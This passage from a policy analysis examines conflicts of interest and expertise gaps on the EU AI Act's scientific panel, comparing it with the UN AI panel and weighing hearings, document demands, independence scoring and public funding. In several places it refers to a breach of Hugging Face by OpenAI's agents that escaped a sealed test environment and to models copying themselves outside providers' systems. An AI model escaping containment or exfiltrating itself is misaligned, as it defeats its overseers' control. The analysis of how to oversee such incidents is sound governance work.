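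| Providers' own security | Mario Fritz | Possibly, as part of cyber risk |
| Risks that emerge from the models themselves | Gleave, Wijk | Yes, as loss of control |
| Measuring computing power | Anderljung, Brundage | No |

Expertise seems most limited in computing power. Anderljung and Brundage have written about compute policy, but checking whether a company has correctly reported the size of a training run takes a different skill. The gap could matter, because a provider just above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations has good reason to dispute how they are counted. The panel may well include someone who could settle such a dispute, since the Commission lists compute measurement among its members' fields, but it is not easy to tell who.

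Providers' own security is a less obvious area where eligible experts are scarce. This includes preventing the theft of model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) and stopping a model from copying itself outside the provider's systems. Academics study attacks on machine-learning systems in general, but companies such as OpenAI and Google keep their methods for guarding weights secret. The people who know these methods are mostly current employees, whom the ban excludes.

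Expertise in biological risk depends on the places open to experts from outside the EU. Nelson is Australian and Pannu is Canadian, so a stricter nationality rule would have excluded them both, regardless of their ties to companies.

### Criticism since the appointments

As of early December 2026, the panel seems to have attracted little public criticism over conflicts of interest, but other AI advisers have attracted more. Four days after the Commission announced the panel, *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reported objections to Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of the engineering company Siemens, who was to advise the Commission on industrial uses of AI. The panel's ban would probably have excluded him if he had applied, because Siemens sells AI products. The Commission evidently doesn't apply the same standard to everyone who advises it on AI.

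The United Nations has its own 40-member scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. In September 2026, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after Ahmed's report on the panel's ties to donors.

Bengio's UN role also raises a question of impartiality. UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In it, Bengio says that the incident raises serious questions about how developers currently train AI agents. He reached that view reasonably, as co-chair of a body that had examined the evidence. But if the Commission made him rapporteur on the same breach, OpenAI's lawyers would quote his statement to challenge his impartiality. The Commission could easily choose someone else to lead that case and still let him take part in the discussion.

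### Finding three people for each case

Filling 60 seats rules out a total shortage of qualified experts, but the Commission chose the number of seats and judged who was qualified, so it could always have filled the panel by offering fewer seats or accepting weaker candidates. A better test is whether it can find a rapporteur and two contributors for a particular case who understand the problem and have no ties to the company involved.

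By that test, a stricter rule would weaken the panel's expertise in some subjects far more than in others. Suppose the Commission had adopted something like the ICCL's standard and it had excluded 46% of members, the share campaigners considered conflicted at the food safety agency in 2017. The Commission would have needed 28 replacements. With more than 1,000 applicants, it could surely have found 28 people with doctorates and no declared conflicts of interest. The panel might have been just as good on discrimination, manipulation or the economic effects of AI.

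Independent experts on containment would be harder to find. If the AI Office wanted a team to examine OpenAI's test environment, the obvious choices on the panel would include Gleave, whose group tests models for OpenAI, and Wijk, who has worked for a group that investigated the breach at OpenAI's invitation. Hilton and Brundage know the company from having worked there, but officials would have to ask both about shares and any agreements they signed on leaving. University researchers such as Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo could judge whether a test measured what OpenAI claimed, but they might never have worked inside an environment like the one that failed. The Commission could probably still assemble three capable people, but it would have much less choice than a list of 60 names suggests. If two of them were busy, it might have to look outside the panel.

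## Getting advice from experts who cannot be appointed

The engineers who build test environments at OpenAI know better than most people how these environments can fail, but the ban on company ties keeps them off the scientific panel. The AI Office can still learn some of what they know. It can hear them as representatives of their employer, demand the company's documents, or consult outside testers with weaker company ties. Over several years, the EU could also pay more people to learn the same things independently. The United Nations, by contrast, let company staff join its own AI panel.

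### Hearing companies in public

Companies can represent themselves in the Advisory Forum, whose 174 members advise the Commission and the AI Board, a body of national government representatives. At a meeting on 16 November 2026, members adopted rules of procedure and split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The AI Office may ask for the Forum's advice on both subjects.

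The Forum is a good source on how the rules work in ordinary businesses. Its co-chair for commercial views, Catarina Nunes Santos, is chief operating officer of Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells software for data analysis and prediction. She can probably tell the AI Office a lot about what compliance costs a firm like hers, but her job gives her no special knowledge of how OpenAI seals off a model. An OpenAI engineer would know, but would be unlikely to describe the weak points in front of competitors and campaigners.

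Forum members have no vote on the scientific panel, though the panel's chair and vice-chair explained their work to the Forum in November. The main danger is that a large company can make the same claim in the Forum, in a written consultation and in a private meeting, and officials who have heard it three times may start to treat it as widely accepted.

A thematic hearing lets the panel put a narrower question to people who know more about it than the panel's members do. Under the European Commission's panel regulation, three members can ask for a hearing, and the chair may then have the secretariat organise it. The panel can use the evidence for its ordinary tasks or for a qualified alert. Three is a low threshold on a panel of 60, although the word "may" seems to let the chair refuse.

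Suppose three members want to know how a model in a sealed environment could have reached the internet. They could ask engineers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same questions. Each engineer would notice where a competitor's answer lacked detail and have a reason to point it out. The panel would then write its own advice, much as EFSA's scientists do after questioning a hearing expert.

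The secretariat must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded. This makes lobbying visible but discourages people from speaking openly. A company will not discuss its defences if the conclusions might help an attacker, and a former employee may stay away if her old employer would learn from the list of participants that she had talked. Attendance is voluntary, and the regulation sets no penalty for a misleading answer at a hearing, whereas a company that gives misleading information in reply to a formal request risks a fine. The regulation also does not specify who chooses the participants, so three like-minded members could invite only people who share their views.

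### Getting the documents instead of the staff

The AI Office can also demand a provider's documents, including at the panel's request. If the Office has the access logs from OpenAI's test environment, for example, it doesn't need to rely on an OpenAI engineer's memory or goodwill. An independent security researcher can read the logs, and OpenAI has no say in her conclusions.

To protect the provider, the regulation also requires the rapporteur and contributors to declare, before they see the material, that they will use it only for the stated purpose, and to describe how they will keep it confidential. The AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk, so a university researcher without a secure computer might be refused documents that she is otherwise well qualified to read.

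Documents may also leave out the most important decisions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that a company has to decide what "safe" means, which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing. Providers don't have to disclose these as decisions. A company could hand over complete records of 40 containment tests without revealing that its staff had planned a 41st and dropped it because the release date was close. A former employee might think to ask whether any planned tests were dropped.

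Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy of such choices, which would make them visible without requiring companies to choose in a particular way. The panel could use it as a list of things to ask about. Writing it would also be a good way to use people with company ties, because a former OpenAI engineer with shares could help write a general list in public without working on any case about OpenAI. Officials would have to watch for questions that she left out, but other contributors could add them.

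Putting outsiders inside AI companies would recover more of what their staff know. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in frontier laboratories. The European Commission has called for experts to join a workshop on embedded evaluations. An outsider who sits near the engineers can ask why they cancelled a test, and may hear about the cancellation before anyone has written it down.

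An evaluator embedded in a company may come to like its staff, and she needs their cooperation every day. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), addresses money more than friendship. Under its conditions, frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluating organisation or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. A fixed fee from the company would apparently be acceptable. The letter also calls for several evaluating organisations at each company, free to report where they disagree, which is a sensible protection against one team growing too friendly with the company. An EU team on public salaries would need the company's money even less, but it would still need its cooperation.

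### Scoring independence instead of banning ties

The AI Office has proposed scoring outside evaluators of the riskiest models on their qualifications and independence. Participants in its July 2026 workshop were broadly positive but raised some concerns and asked for a clearer scoring system, according to the European Commission.

The AI Office responded at the workshop and in a written report on 21 October. It describes the report as its current view, which it may revise as the field develops. The Office chose workshop participants partly for their experience in evaluating models, so some of those who commented on how to score financial independence will probably be scored themselves. They know the work best, but officials should expect them to be lenient about the kinds of income they depend on.

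A score can only reflect the ties that somebody has decided to count. The AI Evaluator Forum has written its own standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, and Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists what he thinks it misses:

- recent jobs, past consultancy and pending job offers
- control by a competitor, which evaluators must disclose but which the standard does not expressly forbid
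- some ties through family, friends and colleagues
- the hope of getting access to the company's models again
- donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

To show how these could combine, he invents a man who co-founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has been asked to invest in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. The example is deliberately absurd, but each tie in it resembles a real one. The scientific panel's declaration form also leaves out several of them.

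The AI Office might be able to score individual advisers in the same way. A score would suit the panel's harder cases, such as the head of a testing group with a contract from Google. Officials would have to ask how much of the group's income came from Google, and they could then take that into account in the score.

Adding a candidate's scores for expertise and independence together would be a mistake. If each were scored out of ten, a red-teamer who earns most of her income from OpenAI might get ten for expertise and two for independence, the same total as a professor with six for each, even though her expertise does not make her any less dependent on OpenAI. Officials would need to set a minimum score for independence that every candidate must meet, however expert they are.

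They would also have to act on low scores, which the Commission did not do when it appointed its forum on capital markets.

An expert's independence also depends on which company the task concerns. The red-teamer might deserve two points for independence in a case about OpenAI and eight on a question about watermarks that affects no particular company. A single score given at appointment would hide this difference, so officials would do better to score members for each task, when they choose a rapporteur. The Court of Justice's reasoning on rival drugs suggests that they should also count ties to the company's close competitors.

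None of this can replace the ban, because the AI Act itself requires members to be independent of any provider. Scoring could still help the Commission choose among eligible candidates without a change in the law.

### Admitting company staff, as the United Nations does

The United Nations' scientific panel on AI summarises research for governments. At least five of its 40 members have current jobs at companies that develop or sell AI, according to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*:

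| Member | Employer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads its AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank, a Russian bank | Managing director of human-centric AI |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Leads research on alignment and democratic governance of frontier AI |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist |

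The EU's ban would exclude all five. The UN received more than 2,600 applications, according to its *FAQ*, so it hardly needed these five to fill seats. It evidently considered a company job compatible with membership. Its members serve in a personal capacity, as members of the EU panel do.

In May 2025, while governments were negotiating the design of the UN's scientific panel on AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an alternative, a central committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government.

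For the UN's panel, governments settled on disclosure of conflicts of interest. A June 2025 draft from the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to declare actual, potential and perceived conflicts. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), made disclosure compulsory, both on nomination and afterwards, but dropped the reference to actual, potential and perceived conflicts. It covers financial, professional and personal interests that may affect impartiality or independence. It also allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation, and bars employees of the UN system but not those of companies such as Meta.

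The resolution doesn't explain what should happen after someone declares a conflict. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments could not agree on detailed principles and left open how the panel would set its rules of procedure. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, has an assembly of member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest. The issue arose when the General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest concerning an expert whom Russia had nominated.

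#### The dispute over donors

The panel's first report came out in the summer of 2026. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found that it named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and that it contained no declarations of individual members' interests. They stressed that these omissions were not evidence that anyone had captured the panel, but they wanted full declarations for every member and a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on recusal.

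Other scientific bodies offered models. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of experts' declarations, while the climate panel keeps them confidential and has a committee review them. Tucker and colleagues preferred publication, given the panel's own warnings about concentrated power in AI. (Dignum had served on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published the article had received Omidyar money. The article discloses both.)

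On 21 September, the panel published its brief on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Four days later, Ahmed reported the panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN's website already listed the members' company jobs, but this had not protected the panel from questions about its less obvious philanthropic ties. Publishing the members' declarations in July would have let readers see which of these ties members had reported, and the UN could have explained how it dealt with them before a journalist asked.

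*The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) then criticised the brief itself for treating the breach mainly as a failure to align a model and neglecting the company's responsibility. This is a little harsh, because the panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (United Nations, 2026), described neglected cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. But a suspicious reader could still wonder whether members employed by AI companies had preferred to discuss models rather than corporate liability. The panel could answer such suspicions more easily if it published who drafted the brief and who stepped aside. Its critics had asked in July for records of its deliberations.

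A member's employer is a poor guide to what she thinks. At an event on the day the brief was published, AFP asked Barral about a former Anthropic employee's warnings of extinction, and she said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Her employer, Google DeepMind, would presumably have welcomed the remark. But New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) shows that Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the panel, also criticised talk of killer robots. AFP named Barral's employer, so its readers could judge for themselves whether it had influenced her answer.

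#### Why the EU could not simply copy this

If Nickel, who works for Meta, helps the UN panel summarise published research on alignment, anyone can check the summary against the papers. The AI Office, unlike the panel, is a regulator. If he helped it question OpenAI, he would be working on a case against one of Meta's competitors, perhaps with access to confidential documents. Disclosing his job would only make it easier for OpenAI to challenge the outcome in court.

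Working at a company doesn't guarantee the knowledge that the AI Office lacks, either. None of the five biographies mentions testing whether a model can escape from a sealed environment. A senior research executive may know less about a particular failure than a junior engineer who would never apply to an international panel.

### Paying for more independent experts

The other approaches rely on experts with ties, but public money could instead increase the number of experts without them. On 16 November 2026, the Commission's chief scientific advisers and its ethics group jointly recommended building independent capacity to evaluate models, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The Commission described a joint statement from the two groups as unusual.

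Advisers' pay is the cheapest thing to address first. The panel regulation provides for "adequate remuneration" under the Commission's ordinary provisions but sets no fee. If the ceiling of €450 a day in the general rules for expert groups applied, a member who worked 40 paid days a year would earn €18,000. Paying all 60 members on that basis would cost €1.08 million a year, far less than the $36 million that Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research in a single grant.

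Such a fee might persuade a professor to give up consultancy work, but it would do little for an engineer who has to leave a full-time job at OpenAI before she can apply. At €450 a day, 220 working days would bring in €99,000, and the panel offers far fewer days than that.

Which work the Commission pays for may matter more than the rate. Members who prepare a qualified alert on their own initiative are not paid for it, because the AI Office hasn't requested the work. A member whose safety group pays her to study dangerous models can spend three weeks on an alert as part of her job, but a professor with lectures to give probably can't. The pay rules therefore leave the panel's most independent power largely to members whose employers are willing to subsidise it, which gives critics of philanthropic funding a better argument than most of those they use. The Commission could fix this by paying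 for a limited number of days' work on alerts, whether or not the panel issues them, so that members have no financial reason to favour issuing one.

Public pay also creates a financial tie. A member who came to depend on paid tasks might hesitate to tell the AI Office that its case was weak. A fixed annual fee for every member would reduce that risk, because officials could not reward agreeable members with more paid work.

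#### Research money and computers

Replacing philanthropic research grants would cost far more than paying advisers. Coefficient Giving alone gave $409 million for AI safety in 2025, so a public programme a tenth that size would need about $41 million a year. The programme would give researchers at groups like FAR.AI or Apollo Research an alternative to money from donors with AI investments and to contracts with the companies they test.

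Public grants need their own conflict rules. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) describes a £720,000 contract that the British government planned to award without competition to Mila, the institute Yoshua Bengio founded. The government's first reason was its "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair of an international report on AI safety. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British funding programme that supports a project he leads. Kahl objects that, although each role may be properly governed, nobody has shown who checks the roles in combination. This is not evidence of wrongdoing, and some overlap is inevitable in a small field. But a European programme could avoid the problem by keeping its grant recipients off the boards that advise on its grants.

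Public computing would help researchers study models that they can download and run themselves. They could learn to build test environments, try to break them and publish what went wrong, without asking a company's permission. But it would not let them examine an unreleased model at OpenAI. The EU would have to use its legal powers to get them access or negotiate it, preferably on terms that prevent the company from withdrawing access after an unwelcome finding.

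#### Training people inside the AI Office

The AI Office has the power to evaluate models, and it can use these evaluations to train its own staff. An official who has helped to test ten models from five companies may eventually know more about how their safeguards compare than an engineer who has seen only one company's, and her salary doesn't depend on any of the five. She could work on evaluations with panel members, so that independent academics also gain some of this knowledge.

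An official with this experience would be hard to keep, as similar government institutes have found. She would be an attractive recruit for any of the companies she had tested. If she left to work on compliance for a provider after two years, the provider would benefit from training the EU had paid for. A waiting period before she could join a provider would help, but it could also put off applicants unless the salary or the work made up for it. Whether or not officials stay, training will come too late for the cases the AI Office was handling in late 2026.

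### Matching the source of advice to the question

Company staff are most useful when someone else can check their answers. An engineer may have a strong reason to mislead the AI Office about whether a test environment had a route to the internet, but the Office can check her answer against the logs. Logs cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, so people with different ties and opinions should debate that openly. Advice on whether to act against a company needs the strictest independence, because the company can challenge the resulting decision in court.

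| Type of question | Example | Option that fits best | How to limit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical fact | Could the model reach the internet from its test environment? | Demand the provider's documents, then question its engineers if the documents are unclear | Have an independent expert check the answers against logs or a new test |
| Risk judgment | How likely is a more capable model to escape from a similar environment? | Ask several evaluators with good independence scores, and hold a hearing that includes company staff | Publish their ties and disagreements, and let independent panel members write the conclusion |
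| Enforcement advice | Do the provider's failures justify a fine? | Use panel members and AI Office staff with no significant ties to the provider or its close rivals, and pay them from public funds | Check for conflicts again when assigning the case, and keep company staff out of the drafting |
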